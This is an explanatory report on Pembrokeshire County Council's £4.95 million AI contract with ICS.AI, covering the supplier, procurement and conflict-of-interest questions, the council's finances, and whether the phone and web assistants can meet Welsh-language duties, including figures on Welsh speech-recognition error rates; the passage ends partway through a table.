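# Pembrokeshire County Council's £4.95 million AI programme with ICS.AI

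## What has Pembrokeshire agreed to buy?

Pembrokeshire County Council, which serves a largely rural county in the far west of Wales, has appointed the British company ICS.AI to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into its services. The contract is worth £4.95 million and runs for an initial three years, with an option to extend. Residents will use some of the systems when they ring the council or visit its website. Others will do internal work, such as handling email and recovering unpaid council tax.

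ICS.AI announced the contract on 11 November 2026 in *Pembrokeshire Council appoints ICS.AI for AI Transformation* (2026), and described the work as the most comprehensive AI adoption programme in Welsh local government. Web searches found no statement on the council's website and no official contract notice, so nearly all the public information about the contract's price, length and scope comes from ICS.AI's announcement.

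### The council

Pembrokeshire has about 125,000 residents, and the council employs about 6,100 people. Like the other 21 councils in Wales, it does all the work that a county council and several district councils share in parts of England. It runs schools, arranges social care for children and adults, deals with housing, and bills households for council tax, a property-based tax that partly funds local services. Callers to the main phone line may therefore want almost anything, from a library's opening hours to help for an elderly parent, and a system that answers that line has to handle the full range of requests.

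Spread evenly over three years, £4.95 million comes to £1.65 million a year, or about £13 for each resident and £270 for each member of staff. The council has much larger commitments, such as the £46.3 million it expects to put towards new schools and leisure facilities in Milford Haven (Sinclair, 2026, *£144m project set to become most expensive in council's history*). The AI contract is still a noticeable sum for a council that has been raising council tax. The increase for 2026-27 was 4.6 per cent, or £75.99 for an average Band D property (Pembrokeshire Herald, *Pembrokeshire 2026-2027 council tax to rise by 4.6 per cent*).

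The council launched a web chatbot called Penfro some years ago. The Pembrokeshire Herald's *Meet 'Penfro'* reported that it answered 4,592 questions in its first month, on matters such as term dates and broken street lights. That figure does not measure how many residents got what they needed. Council staff also use Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook, Teams and Word, under a licensing deal that the Pembrokeshire Herald's *Pembrokeshire Council to spend over £2m on Microsoft contract* put at about £2.1 million. This is relevant to the new contract because ICS.AI builds its products on Microsoft's technology.

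### What the contract covers

Generative AI is software that produces text or speech in reply to a request, using patterns it has learned from large amounts of data. Its answers can be wrong even when they are fluent. The neighbouring council of Carmarthenshire adopted a policy on generative AI in January 2026. Nation.Cymru's *Council signs off on controlled use of generative AI* (2026) notes that the software does not "know" facts in the ordinary sense, so staff must check what it writes.

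An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as reading an email, looking up a record and drafting a reply. A mistake in one step can affect the later ones, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has an effect only if somebody relies on it.

A use case is a specific task the council could use AI for, such as answering questions about missed bin collections or summarising a social worker's visit. The AI assessment, which ICS.AI led before the contract, listed 108 use cases at Pembrokeshire.

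The first phase contains these systems:

- A phone assistant answers the council's phone line, talks with the caller, and either deals with the matter or passes the call to staff.
- A web assistant answers written questions on the council's website.
- A chat and note-taking tool helps staff to draft documents, find information and write up meetings.
- An inbox system handles incoming email.
- A drafting tool prepares Individual Development Plans, the statutory documents in Wales that set out the support a child or young person with additional learning needs must receive.
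- A debt recovery system helps the council to collect overdue council tax.

Further services are to follow in later phases, and with 108 use cases on the list there is no shortage of candidates.

Pembrokeshire is buying six systems, which come from all three parts of ICS.AI's platform. MSP Channel's *ICS.AI launches unified AI platform for UK public sector* described those parts as a "front door" for the public, assistants for staff, and a back office in which AI agents carry out whole processes. ICS.AI already sells the staff tools elsewhere. Think Digital Partners' *ICS.AI aims for £5 million in savings per council* (2025) described a staff assistant with more than 1,800 ready-made prompts for particular council jobs, which help employees write standard letters to residents or summarise long policies. A companion product, SMART: Notes, records and transcribes conversations, then turns the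 transcripts into documents. ICS.AI designed it with front-line teams such as social care in mind.

### The supplier

ICS.AI, based in Basingstoke in southern England, sells AI systems to public bodies. The present company dates from May 2018, but the business behind it began in 1994 and spent years building document-sharing and office systems on Microsoft software before it turned to chatbots. Martin Neale, its founder and chief executive, controls the company. Companies House's *ICS.AI LTD*, an entry in the official register of British companies, lists him as holding 75 per cent or more of the voting rights. Endole's *ICS.Ai Ltd*, a commercial summary of the company's filings, lists four shareholders, and CorpSignals' *Ics.ai Ltd*, which includes filings from 2026, still shows a single controlling owner.

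ICS.AI is a small company for a job of this size. Endole lists 20 employees for the year to June 2024, down from 26 the year before, with net assets of £1.87 million and £371,000 in the bank. The company's own figures, reported in a TechRound profile from about the same period, were a team of 40 and a plan to reach 150 within a year. Contractors, or people who joined after June 2024, might explain part of the gap in headcount. By July 2025, the company aimed to hire more than 50 people and double in size by 2026, according to IT Brief UK's *ICS.AI secures £6.3m contract & reports 127% revenue rise* (2025). The 127 per cent rise is hard to interpret because ICS.AI's filed accounts do not disclose its turnover, so there is no public base figure for the percentage.

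ICS.AI's size matters to Pembrokeshire because the company has underwritten £2.5 million of savings and efficiencies, on condition that the council makes the agreed changes. That is more than the company's net assets in its June 2024 accounts. Those accounts are more than two years old, and ICS.AI has won sizeable contracts since, so its position may now be much stronger. A council relying on the guarantee would want to see the newer figures.

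The company does have a long list of public-sector clients. Its home page, *AI Transformation*, lists councils in Derby, Telford and Wrekin, Bristol and Renfrewshire, several universities, an NHS trust, and one Welsh institution, the further education college Coleg y Cymoedd. More have joined recently, including Solihull Council. *Solihull Council appoints ICS.AI for AI discovery phase* (Salivio, 2026) reported a 24-week study of where AI might help in the council's social care, public health and other services.

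Pembrokeshire's programme costs £1.65 million a year, more than three times Hillingdon's annual cost and somewhat below Cheshire East's £2.1 million. Cheshire East's three-year, £6.3 million deal is the nearest match. Horton (2025) reported in *Hillingdon Council rolling out AI for residents' queries* that Hillingdon, in west London, is paying £1 million over two years for phone and web assistants. Nottingham agreed to pay £311,644 over two years for an assistant for residents, according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2024), the government's listing of public contracts.

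Pembrokeshire's contract costs more per resident, at £13 a year compared with about £5 in Cheshire East, which has roughly 400,000 residents. The two packages may differ in content, and some of the work, such as connecting the software to a council's records, costs much the same whatever the council's size. A smaller council has to recover a similar outlay from savings on fewer phone calls and staff hours.

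### The technology underneath

ICS.AI's systems run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, through which organisations rent computing power in Microsoft's data centres. Mark Say reported in *Hillingdon Council launches AI customer service platform* that Hillingdon's version of the phone product, a voice assistant, also uses Microsoft technology and connects to the council's existing telephone system.

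The fullest public description of how the parts fit together is in two documents that ICS.AI wrote in January 2026 for G-Cloud, a government catalogue from which public bodies buy cloud services. *SMART: Staff Copilot for Schools & MATs* (2026), one of the two, covers a version of the staff assistant for schools, but it also describes the platform that the company's products share. When a user asks a question, the software first searches a store of documents that the organisation has approved. It then sends the relevant passages to a language model, the kind of generative AI that writes text, which produces an answer that cites them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model is less likely to invent an answer when it has relevant text to work from, but the answer can still be wrong if the search fetches the wrong passage, the approved document is out of date, or the model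 misinterprets the text.

The platform also sends each request to one of several language models, depending on the customer's rules, the cost and the performance required. Permissions limit which tools an AI agent may use, and "approval gates" pause the process until a person agrees. It is up to the council and its supplier how many of these gates to switch on, and for which tasks.

The second document, ICS.AI's *SMART: Data – Local Government* (2026), describes a service that prepares a council's records for use by AI. ICS.AI promises to keep data in the United Kingdom, although it accepts customers whose Azure subscription is in either the UK or the EU. Customers must already have this subscription. If Pembrokeshire's contract has the same requirement, the council could have to pay Microsoft's computing charges on top of the £4.95 million.

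### ICS.AI's move into Wales

On 24 November 2026, thirteen days after the Pembrokeshire announcement, ICS.AI announced a Welsh office and a plan to recruit up to 15 people. ITPro's *ICS.AI taps Kyle Burke to lead Wales expansion* named Kyle Burke, previously a director in the global IT division of the drug company AstraZeneca, as head of the new operation. The new posts would cover AI adoption, consultancy and technical leadership. Burke's job includes building relationships with other Welsh authorities.

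Fifteen people would be a large addition to a company that had 20 employees in mid-2024, but "up to 15" is a maximum, and ITPro reported no timetable for reaching it. Pembrokeshire would benefit from having support staff nearby, some of whom may speak Welsh. The council is ICS.AI's first large reference customer in Wales, where the company has 21 other councils to approach. ICS.AI therefore has a strong interest in both making the project work and describing it favourably.

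### What is not on the public record

Pembrokeshire's other software purchases suggest what an official notice would add. When the council extended its finance system contract, it published a notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site. Pembrokeshire County Council's *Finance Information Management System* (2025) gives the price as £565,737 without VAT and £678,885 with it, the signing date as 15 October 2025, and the term as two years from 3 December. The council also publishes notices for small purchases. Pembrokeshire County Council's *Care Costing Tool* (2026) covers a contract worth £55,000 before VAT. Both notices appeared the day after signing.

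No such notice for the ICS.AI contract has come to light. It may not be due yet, because the Procurement Act 2023 normally allows an authority 30 days from entering into a contract to publish the details. A contract signed in early or mid-November could still be within that period at the start of December. A notice may also exist on Sell2Wales, the Welsh Government's procurement site.

Until one appears, nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether the £4.95 million includes VAT. Councils can usually reclaim VAT on what they buy for their public functions, so the cost to the council's budget is the price without VAT. That is £4.95 million if the announced price excludes VAT, or £4.125 million if it includes VAT at 20 per cent. The £825,000 difference is a third of the savings ICS.AI has guaranteed.

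The signing date and the dates when each system will go live are also missing; 11 November is only the date of ICS.AI's announcement. A phone assistant that starts in the eighteenth month would have only half of the initial three-year term to earn back its cost. The contract would show when the three years begin, what an extension would cost, and which changes the council must make before the guarantee applies.

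ICS.AI has also not named the language models that Pembrokeshire will use. The platform switches between models, so there may be more than one, and the mix could change during the contract. The choice affects residents because models differ in how often they make mistakes and in how well they handle Welsh, which has far less written material to train on than English.

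## Why did the council turn to AI, and how did it choose the supplier?

### The council's finances

Pembrokeshire planned to spend £347.4 million in 2026-27. Sinclair (2026), in *£2.2m projected overspend prompts council spending freeze*, reported that the first-quarter forecast put the year's spending at £349.6 million, which is £2.2 million, or about 0.6 per cent, over budget. On 7 September the council's Cabinet, the group of councillors who take most of its main decisions, froze all non-essential spending. Such freezes were common in the early 2020s, but the council had not needed one during its recent underspends.

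Three items total nearly £2.4 million, more than the whole overspend. Support for pupils with additional learning needs was heading for £1.166 million over budget. School and college transport added £0.6 million, partly because of fuel prices, and a rise in the mileage allowance from 45p to 55p, backdated to April, added another £0.6 million. The rest of the council was therefore running slightly under budget. Will Bramble, the chief executive, made the same point to Cabinet, and Jon Haswell, the director of resources, told councillors that the first quarter often produces the bleakest forecast of the year.

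A grant might also ease the largest pressure, the overspend on additional learning needs. The Welsh Government had proposed an extra £40 million for these needs in 2026-27 and the same again in each of the next two years, but the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, voted that budget down, so the council left the money out of its forecast. Pembrokeshire has about 4 per cent of the Welsh population, so a proportional share would be roughly £1.6 million. That would cover the overspend, although such grants do not follow population exactly.

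AI would do little about any of the three. A phone assistant would not reduce the cost of running school buses. The drafting tool for Individual Development Plans may save staff time, but most of the expense is the support promised in the plans. To help the budget, the ICS.AI contract would have to reduce the hours staff spend on calls, email and paperwork, or increase the amount of council tax collected. The contract costs an average of £1.65 million a year, equal to three-quarters of the forecast overspend.

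The longer-term argument for the AI programme is stronger. Pembrokeshire County Council's *Annual Self-Assessment 2024-25* describes demand for adult social care as easing but still very high. Demand for children's services rose early in 2024-25, then steadied and began to fall towards the end of the year. The council finished that year £2.0 million under budget but still expected financial pressure to continue. It has since raised council tax by 4.6 per cent, and doing so every year would draw complaints.

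The council also has difficulty recruiting, and has offered relocation packages, one-off payments to new starters ("golden hellos") and extra pay for posts that are hard to fill. Software that takes over routine work is worth more to an employer with vacancies than to one that can hire easily. But the benefit may then be that work gets done sooner, which does not give a council money to cover an overspend.

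### A change programme that had lost its way

Pembrokeshire had been trying to change how it works for nearly a decade before it hired ICS.AI. A report to Cabinet, quoted by Tenby Today (2026), dated the council's transformation programme to 2016-17 and said that in recent years it had "lacked some focus and required review". The council's self-assessment said that individual services had changed a good deal, but nobody was directing the work across the whole authority.

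Cabinet responded by setting up a Transformation and Innovation Board. Pembrokeshire County Council's *Cabinet* (2025), the webcast page for the meeting of 28 April 2025, lists the Board's arrangements as item 7. The Cabinet member for residents' services chairs the Board, and the director of resources is the senior officer accountable for the programme. The Board's four themes are digital technology and AI, preventive work with people aged up to 25, redesigning services, and climate change. So AI was on the council's agenda at least 16 months before the ICS.AI contract began, as one of several ways to save money and improve services.

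The redesign theme partly conflicts with the AI programme. It draws on the methods of Vanguard, a consultancy that the council has used in adult social care. Vanguard is known for the idea of "failure demand", meaning calls and visits that occur only because an organisation did not do something, or did not do it properly, the first time. A team using these methods would ask why a resident had to ring about a missed bin collection and try to prevent the next one, whereas a phone assistant makes the call cheaper to handle. The two approaches can work together, since the council could use records of what callers ask to find where services are failing. But if the redesign succeeds, there will be fewer calls for the assistant to handle, and a savings estimate based on today's call volumes will be too high.

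Outside reviewers had by then given the council a fairly good report. According to the self-assessment, Audit Wales, which audits Welsh public bodies, made no further recommendations in its latest follow-up work on the council's governance. A panel of four outsiders then spent four days at the council in October 2025. The Pembrokeshire Herald's *Independent panel gives positive verdict on Pembrokeshire County Council* reported that the panel found the council effective and its Cabinet cohesive. Three of the panel's seven recommendations, on scrutiny arrangements, corporate capacity, and transformation and innovation, bear directly on a large technology contract.

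Cabinet received an update on the Board's work on 12 January 2026. The webcast page for that meeting, Pembrokeshire County Council's *Cabinet* (2026), shows that the head of ICT spoke on the item, as did the directors of education and of social care and housing. The directors' services are prominent in the first phase of the ICS.AI programme.

The political leadership changed soon afterwards. Jon Harvey, the leader since May 2024, decided not to stand again at the annual meeting in May 2026, and by September he was the Cabinet member for finance. The next council elections are in May 2027, so a council that did not award the contract will oversee most of it.

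### The AI assessment

The AI assessment turned the council's general interest in AI into a list of things to buy. According to ICS.AI's announcement of the contract, more than 100 staff took part in over 40 hours of workshops covering 25 service areas, which produced 108 use cases.

Forty hours of workshops across 25 service areas is a little over an hour and a half for each, or about 22 minutes for each of the 108 use cases, which suggests a broad survey. In 22 minutes, staff can describe a task and guess how long it takes them. Measuring the task would require someone to time a sample of cases, count how many arrive each month and check how many are too complicated for software. ICS.AI's consultants presumably did a lot of work outside the workshops, and the quality of the savings estimates depends on how much of this measurement they did for the most valuable use cases. Neither the assessment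 nor a summary of its method appears to be public.

The company sells this kind of study as a standard product. Through its *AI Transformation Assessment Service*, listed in the government's online catalogue, ICS.AI offers to assess a customer's readiness for AI, document possible uses and estimate the return on each. The listed features include a "comprehensive justification for investments". Many business cases end up as justifications, but public bodies in Wales are supposed to use them to compare several options for a large investment, including carrying on as they are. A study that begins by looking for uses of AI is unlikely to show that a simpler web form or one more member of staff would do the job better.

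ICS.AI has taken a similar approach with other councils. An assessment at Derby took 45 hours of workshops, also involved more than 100 staff, and narrowed 261 ideas to 54 priorities. Solihull's 24-week study covers four service areas in its first phase. According to ICS.AI's own account, *Solihull Council begins AI discovery programme to identify opportunities across key services*, the study will produce "decision-ready business cases" for later investment. Solihull has therefore paid for a study without yet committing to further investment. Pembrokeshire may have done the same, but the date and price of its assessment have not been found.

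### What the council's records show

*Tenders and Contracts*, the register of current agreements on Pembrokeshire County Council's website, lists a contract with ICS.AI titled "AI Copilot Transformation Bundle for Councils - SMART". The contract runs from 24 August 2026 to 23 August 2029, dates that the announcement left out, with a possible extension of 12 months. The entry gives no price, but the supplier, the three-year term and the option to extend all match the announcement, so this is almost certainly the £4.95 million contract.

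The three-year term had therefore been running for 11 weeks when ICS.AI announced the deal on 11 November. If the council signed by 24 August and the 30-day rule in the Procurement Act 2023 applied, the contract notice was due by 23 September. Searches have not found one. Unless they missed it, the notice would now be more than two months late.

The council was still publishing such notices that summer. A nearby entry in the register is for a BT contract for school web filtering, which started on 1 October. Pembrokeshire County Council's *Webfiltering Platform* (2026), which appears to concern the same purchase, is a contract details notice dated 11 August, seven weeks earlier.

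One explanation is that the council bought the system through a framework, an agreement that a central body negotiates with many suppliers so that councils can buy from them without running a full tender. G-Cloud, the catalogue for which ICS.AI wrote product descriptions in January 2026, works this way. A buyer lists its requirements, searches the catalogue, compares the services that fit, and orders the best one. Purchases from frameworks set up before February 2025 still fall under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which do not require the same notice.

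A direct purchase from a framework looks more likely than an open tender, but the council has not confirmed either. "AI Copilot Transformation Bundle for Councils" reads like the name of a catalogue product, whereas councils usually give their own tenders a plain description of what they need. Recent versions of the G-Cloud framework have allowed contracts of up to three years with one extension of up to 12 months, the same term as in the register. That match is weak evidence, because Pembrokeshire uses the same term for other things, including its bulk mailing service and a framework for small building works. An open competition would have needed a public tender notice well before August, and none has turned up.

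It is also unclear who approved the purchase. Cabinet received another update from the Transformation and Innovation Board on 7 September, at the meeting that froze non-essential spending. The agenda on Pembrokeshire County Council's *Cabinet* (2026) page lists the update as item 20 and does not mention ICS.AI. The contract had already been running for two weeks, so the freeze and any discussion of the contract came too late to stop the purchase. Cabinet could have approved the contract when it met on 6 or 30 July, perhaps in a private session, which councils may hold when a report contains commercially sensitive information.

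A senior officer may have made the decision instead, under powers that councillors had delegated. The council publishes logs of such decisions, titled *Delegated Decisions*, but the available copies are too old to show whether this happened. The assistant chief executive's log ends in March 2025, and the director of resources' log ends in November 2024.

The older entries show how officers have bought services before. In March 2024 the assistant chief executive approved a direct award through a health service framework. In April and June of that year the same officer signed two "exception reports" to appoint Vanguard, which had previously helped the council with transformation. An exception report records a departure from the council's normal purchasing rules. In 2013, for example, the director of finance's log recorded three exceptions for care contracts on the ground that there was no genuine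 competition. The exceptions for Vanguard do not mean that the council used the same procedure to appoint ICS.AI.

ICS.AI's announcement refers to a "rigorous scrutiny process". In Welsh local government, scrutiny usually means that committees of councillors outside the Cabinet question its decisions and can ask it to reconsider them. ICS.AI may have meant this, or only that officers examined the proposal carefully. No committee report or minute about the contract has been found. The difference matters because a committee can ask in public whether the council should be buying the software at all, beyond the officers' checks that it works and the figures add up.

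### When the assessor wins the work

ICS.AI led the study of what Pembrokeshire needed and then won the contract to supply it. A council has good practical reasons to accept this. Over 100 employees had already explained their work to the company, and a new supplier would have had to ask many of them again. ICS.AI also knows its own products, so it can say with some confidence which tasks they can handle, whereas a general consultant might recommend something that nobody sells. A council with limited technical staff may gain more from a quick start than from a longer comparison of suppliers.

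The best argument for the arrangement is that ICS.AI has underwritten £2.5 million of savings and efficiencies, so it could lose money if its estimates prove badly wrong. A consultancy that only gives advice is paid whether or not the advice is right.

That protection covers only the lower end of the estimates. A company can promise £2.5 million while forecasting much more, and the council has no assurance about the rest. The promise also depends on the council making agreed changes, so the two sides could dispute who is at fault for a shortfall. The AI assessment may cause a further problem. To show that a system has saved time, the two sides need to agree how long the work took beforehand. If that figure comes from ICS.AI's workshops, the supplier has helped to set the baseline for measuring its own performance. A check by the council's auditors or another outside body would resolve much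 of this concern.

The first objection is that a company selling AI systems gains from finding many uses for them, and from rating highly the uses its own products can serve. ICS.AI's consultants could favour its products even in good faith, because they know their own software best and will see uses for it that they would not see for a competitor's.

Pembrokeshire's contracts register shows that the council has been paying Beam Up Ltd since September 2025 for Magic Notes, an AI tool that writes up social workers' conversations. The contract lasts until September 2028. The first phase of the ICS.AI programme includes another note-taking tool. The council may have good reasons to run both, for instance if the new one serves departments outside social care. But an assessor with nothing to sell would have had no financial interest in recommending a second product over the alternative of using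 Magic Notes more widely.

Rival suppliers were also at a disadvantage, because by the time the council was ready to buy, ICS.AI knew which departments were keen, which older computer systems would be hard to connect and what savings the council hoped for. Another company would have had to guess, and would probably have raised its price to cover the risk. Without rival bids, the council also lost its best evidence of a fair price. Renfrewshire Council in Scotland, another ICS.AI customer, chose the company through a competitive tender.

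Procurement law allows an adviser to become a supplier, within limits. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which has governed most new purchasing by Welsh councils since February 2025, a council may talk to suppliers while it works out what it needs. It must then take steps to ensure that those suppliers do not gain an unfair advantage, and must exclude any supplier whose unfair advantage it cannot remove. It must also identify and deal with conflicts of interest, and keep a written assessment of them. The Welsh Government has made its own regulations on some details, such as the content of notices, but these duties apply in Wales as they do in England.

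The Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which would apply to an order from an older framework, set similar rules. If a company that advised on a purchase then wants to bid, the council has to protect competition, for example by giving the other bidders the same information and enough time to use it. The council can exclude the company only as a last resort, and must first let it show that its earlier role would not distort the competition.

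These safeguards work best when several companies are bidding. In a tender, Pembrokeshire could have given every bidder the AI assessment and let them all price the same 108 use cases. In a direct purchase from a catalogue, there may be no other bidders to share it with, and the company that carried out the assessment gains its advantage earlier, when the council writes its requirements. If officers based those requirements on ICS.AI's assessment, ICS.AI's product was always likely to fit them best, even if everyone followed the rules.

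Pembrokeshire County Council has been more open about a purchase from an existing supplier before. In 2025 it decided to extend its finance system without a competition, at about a ninth of the announced price of the AI contract. It published a transparency notice on 16 September, ten days before the earliest date on which it could sign, which gave competitors a chance to object. The notice has headings for the reason for the direct award and for the conflicts assessment. The law does not require such a notice for an order placed through a framework, but the council could still publish its reasons for choosing ICS.AI, along with its conflicts assessment if it made one.

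## How will the phone and web assistants work, and can they serve Welsh speakers equally?

Most residents who come across the new systems will do so by ringing the council. According to ICS.AI's announcement, the phone assistant is to handle more than 230,000 calls a year, or about 630 a day. It must work in Welsh as well as English, because the council has a legal duty to treat Welsh no less favourably than English. Speech software generally makes more mistakes in Welsh than in English, so the assistant could work well for most callers but not for Welsh speakers.

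### A call about a missed bin

Searches found no technical description of Pembrokeshire's phone assistant, so the steps below show how such systems usually handle a call, with ICS.AI's own details where the company has published them. In this example, a resident rings to report that the bin lorry has missed their street.

Speech recognition software first turns the caller's voice into text. Background noise, a weak mobile signal or an unusual street name can all cause errors in the text. Ordinary phone lines also carry a narrower range of sound than the recordings researchers normally use to test this software. If the caller says "Tuesday" and the software writes "Thursday", every later step uses the wrong day unless the assistant reads the details back.

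The system then identifies the request. It could confuse a report of a missed collection with an order for a new bin or a question about the next collection, since all three mention bins and days. ICS.AI's *SMART* catalogue entry describes a 30-day trial of the phone product, with AI trained on more than 1,000 council scenarios and set up for the customer's ten most common queries. Missed bins are a routine enquiry for any council, so identifying the request should be one of the easier steps.

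Next, the software searches the council's approved pages for the relevant passage. ICS.AI documents this retrieval method for its platform. The page the software finds may not cover an exception. For example, the council changed some collection days over Christmas in 2024-25, and an assistant with only the normal timetable would have given some callers the wrong day.

The phone assistant would need access to the waste service's live records to tell a caller whether the lorry has been down a particular street, and permission to add to those records to log a missed collection. Neither the council nor ICS.AI appears to have said whether it will have this access. Without it, the assistant could only pass on the kind of instructions found on a web page, and the caller would still have to fill in a form or speak to someone.

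A language model then writes the answer, and may add something that is not on the page, such as a promise that the crew will return tomorrow. Speech synthesis reads the answer aloud. A voice designed for English can make a Welsh street name unrecognisable, and the caller has no text to check.

If the assistant cannot deal with the matter, or the caller asks for a person, it should pass the call to staff. In Hillingdon, ICS.AI connected its phone product to the existing telephone system, so the assistant could presumably transfer calls to Pembrokeshire's usual queues. In a good handover, the adviser gets a summary of the call so far, and the caller doesn't have to join the back of a queue and explain everything again. The assistant may also fail to hand over a call because it has given a wrong answer and treated the enquiry as finished.

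Small failure rates add up over a chain like this. If each of the five steps before the handover went right 95 per cent of the time, and the failures were independent, all five would go right in only about 77 per cent of calls (0.95⁵). This is only an illustration, because real systems can recover from some mistakes by asking the caller to confirm a detail. Some newer voice products replace several of the steps with a single model that takes in and produces sound. It is not clear which design Pembrokeshire will get.

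### What the web assistant shares with the phone

The web assistant works much like the phone assistant, but it needs no speech recognition or synthesis because the resident types the question and reads the reply. Hickman's *Derby City Council launches UK’s first generative AI phone assistant* quotes ICS.AI's chief executive describing Derby's system as "channel-agnostic" and multilingual, with Microsoft's Azure AI behind both phone and web. "Channel-agnostic" means that one system answers questions however they arrive. If Pembrokeshire's works the same way, an error on a council page would affect both services, and correcting the page would improve both.

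Someone using the website can follow a link to the source and reread a confusing answer. The web assistant also starts with an advantage in Welsh. *Artificial Intelligence and the Welsh language* (2025), a policy statement by the Welsh Language Commissioner, the language's regulator, says many language models can already process Welsh to a high standard, but providers do not always switch this ability on. Some chatbots on platforms such as WhatsApp begin in Welsh and then tell the user that they do not support it.

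Even a model fluent in Welsh needs Welsh pages as sources for its answers. The Welsh Language Commissioner found that Pembrokeshire had broken the rules for its website because it did not provide information about petitions, or a link to them, in Welsh. The meetings and minutes page was also unavailable in Welsh when the complainant looked for it. The Commissioner ordered the council to review how it checks both versions of the site and to write practical advice for staff. Where a Welsh page is missing, the assistant would have to translate the English one as it answers, or leave the question to staff.

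### How many calls come in Welsh?

The council's contact centre took 6,903 calls in Welsh in 2024-25, up 2 per cent from 6,764 the year before. Welsh calls would be about 3 per cent of the 230,000 calls if both figures are drawn from the same set.

ICS.AI's figure of "more than 230,000" calls and the council's Welsh-language figure very probably both cover calls to the main council number. Pembrokeshire County Council's *Welsh language Standards Annual Report* for 2023-24 gives 229,353 calls in English and 6,764 in Welsh to that number, a total of 236,117, which is close to ICS.AI's figure. The council used the same Welsh figure as the starting point for the 2 per cent rise, so the document reporting that rise also counts calls to the main number. On the council's 2023-24 figures, the Welsh share was 2.9 per cent. No English figure for 2024-25 has been found to complete the check for that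 year.

English calls had fallen by 24 per cent in five years, from 300,233 in 2018-19. Over the same period, Welsh calls rose from 4,551 to a peak of 8,791 in 2021-22, then fell. If English calls have continued to decline, the phone assistant may have fewer than 230,000 calls to handle.

About 17 per cent of the county's residents said in the 2021 census that they could speak Welsh, so most Welsh speakers seem to ring in English. Some will prefer English, while others may expect a longer wait or doubt that the adviser can help them in Welsh. The council's figures show that Welsh-language callers had a shorter wait in 2024-25, averaging 32 seconds compared with 53 for English-language callers.

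Welsh accounts for an even smaller share of web traffic. In 2023-24 the Welsh website had 2,856 users, fewer than one in 200 of the total, while the English one had 609,354. The Welsh site's user numbers fell by 40 per cent in 2024-25, and the English site's by 24 per cent. The council suggested that people might be using other channels, including social media and its online accounts.

### What does the law require?

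The Welsh Language Standards legally require Welsh public bodies to offer services in Welsh and to treat Welsh no less favourably than English. They are based on the Welsh Language (Wales) Measure 2011 and regulations from 2015, according to Pembrokeshire County Council's *Welsh language Standards Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). The Welsh Language Commissioner decides which standards apply to each body and lists them in a compliance notice.

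Pembrokeshire's list is in the Welsh Language Commissioner's *Compliance Notice* (2015). Several of its phone standards, in force since 30 March 2016, bear directly on the assistant:

- The council must greet callers to its main number in Welsh and tell them that a Welsh service is available (standards 8 and 9).
- It must deal with the call in Welsh if the caller wishes, until the call has to go to a specialist who does not speak Welsh and no Welsh-speaking colleague is available on that subject (standard 11).
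- Any Welsh service must have the same phone number as the English one (standard 13).
- Performance indicators for phone calls must not treat Welsh calls less favourably (standard 15).
- When no Welsh service is available, the council must tell callers, in Welsh, when it will be (standard 17).
- Automated phone systems must provide "the complete automated service in Welsh" (standard 22).

Standard 22 is the most important of these for the new system. A phone assistant is an automated telephone system on any ordinary reading, even though the Commissioner issued the notice years before generative AI could hold a phone conversation. Because the standard requires a "complete" service, the council could not offer a Welsh speaker only a recorded greeting and a transfer if an English speaker can report a missed bin from start to finish. The allowance in standard 11 for a shortage of Welsh speakers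 concerns transfers to staff, so it would not excuse an assistant that works only in English.

Pembrokeshire's rules on transferring calls are less demanding than those in some other places. In neighbouring Carmarthenshire, the county council's guidance *On the phone* tells employees to provide the whole call in Welsh, even after a transfer. In January 2026 the Welsh Language Commissioner published findings on a complaint from a member of the public that Cardiff Council had failed to provide a Welsh phone service to someone arranging an appointment. That case concerned standard 10, which is not in Pembrokeshire's notice, but it shows that one person's complaint can lead to published findings.

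The main duty that applies to the web assistant is standard 52. Under it, the council must ensure that every page of its website has its text available in Welsh and works fully in Welsh, and it must not treat Welsh less favourably than English on the site.

The Commissioner's July 2025 statement on AI explains how the regulator intends to apply these duties. It adopts a precautionary principle of guarding against possible risks while encouraging responsible innovation, and it urges organisations to test AI systems in Welsh before using them with the public. It lists chatbots that work only in English and voice systems that "function effectively in English only" among the uses likely to break the standards. A phone assistant with a Welsh option could fall into the second group if it regularly misheard callers speaking Welsh.

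The statement sets no minimum accuracy. The Commissioner expects AI systems to use Welsh "correctly and naturally" but does not define the phrase in detail, because the right standard depends on the service and its users. Organisations can ask competent Welsh speakers to review the output, compare it with recognised language standards, and collect feedback from users. The Commissioner also plans periodic audits.

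One difficult case is an assistant that works internally in English. It would translate a Welsh caller's question, find an English page, write an answer in English and translate it into Welsh. The Commissioner considers it inappropriate to machine-translate documents or official communications without human review. It is debatable whether a spoken reply about bin collections is an official communication, and nobody can review each reply before the caller hears it. Using the council's own Welsh pages would avoid much of the problem, because staff can check those in advance.

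### How accurately can software transcribe Welsh?

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate. A tester compares the software's transcript with what the speaker actually said and counts the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

A caller might say, "You did not empty my food bin on Tuesday," and the software might write, "You did empty my food bin on a Thursday." It has left out "not", added "a" and replaced "Tuesday" with "Thursday". That is three errors in nine spoken words, a word error rate of 33 per cent.

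The extra "a" does no harm, but the missing "not" reverses the meaning, and the wrong day could send the council to the wrong collection round. The word error rate counts all three mistakes equally, so it is only a rough guide to whether a call will go well. It can also exceed 100 per cent if the software adds enough words that nobody said. A language model can often identify the request from a transcript with errors, because "empty" and "food bin" are strong clues, but it is much less likely to correct a wrong surname or house number.

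Much of the published work on Welsh speech recognition comes from the Language Technologies Unit at Bangor University, which releases its models under the name techiaith. One of its bilingual models has an average word error rate of 20.3 per cent across four test sets covering Welsh and English. Another, *whisper-large-v3-ft-cv-cy-en*, has a word error rate of 26.2 per cent for Welsh and 15.4 per cent for English on recordings from the same collection, making its error rate about 1.7 times as high in Welsh.

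The newest results cover very different kinds of speech. The Welsh model in BuzzASR, a 2026 suite of 102 single-language speech models, has the lowest error rates for Welsh in the table below. techiaith's *whisper-large-v3-ft-verbatim-cy-en* is intended for spontaneous speech. techiaith's *Kaldi / Vosk Welsh Speech Recognition*, released in July 2026, is much smaller and can transcribe speech as it is spoken, using an ordinary computer processor.

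| Model | Test recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| BuzzASR, Welsh | Read aloud (Common Voice 25) | 5.98% |
| BuzzASR, Welsh | Read aloud (FLEURS) | 17.45% |
| techiaith, bilingual | Read aloud, Welsh (Common Voice) | 26.20% |
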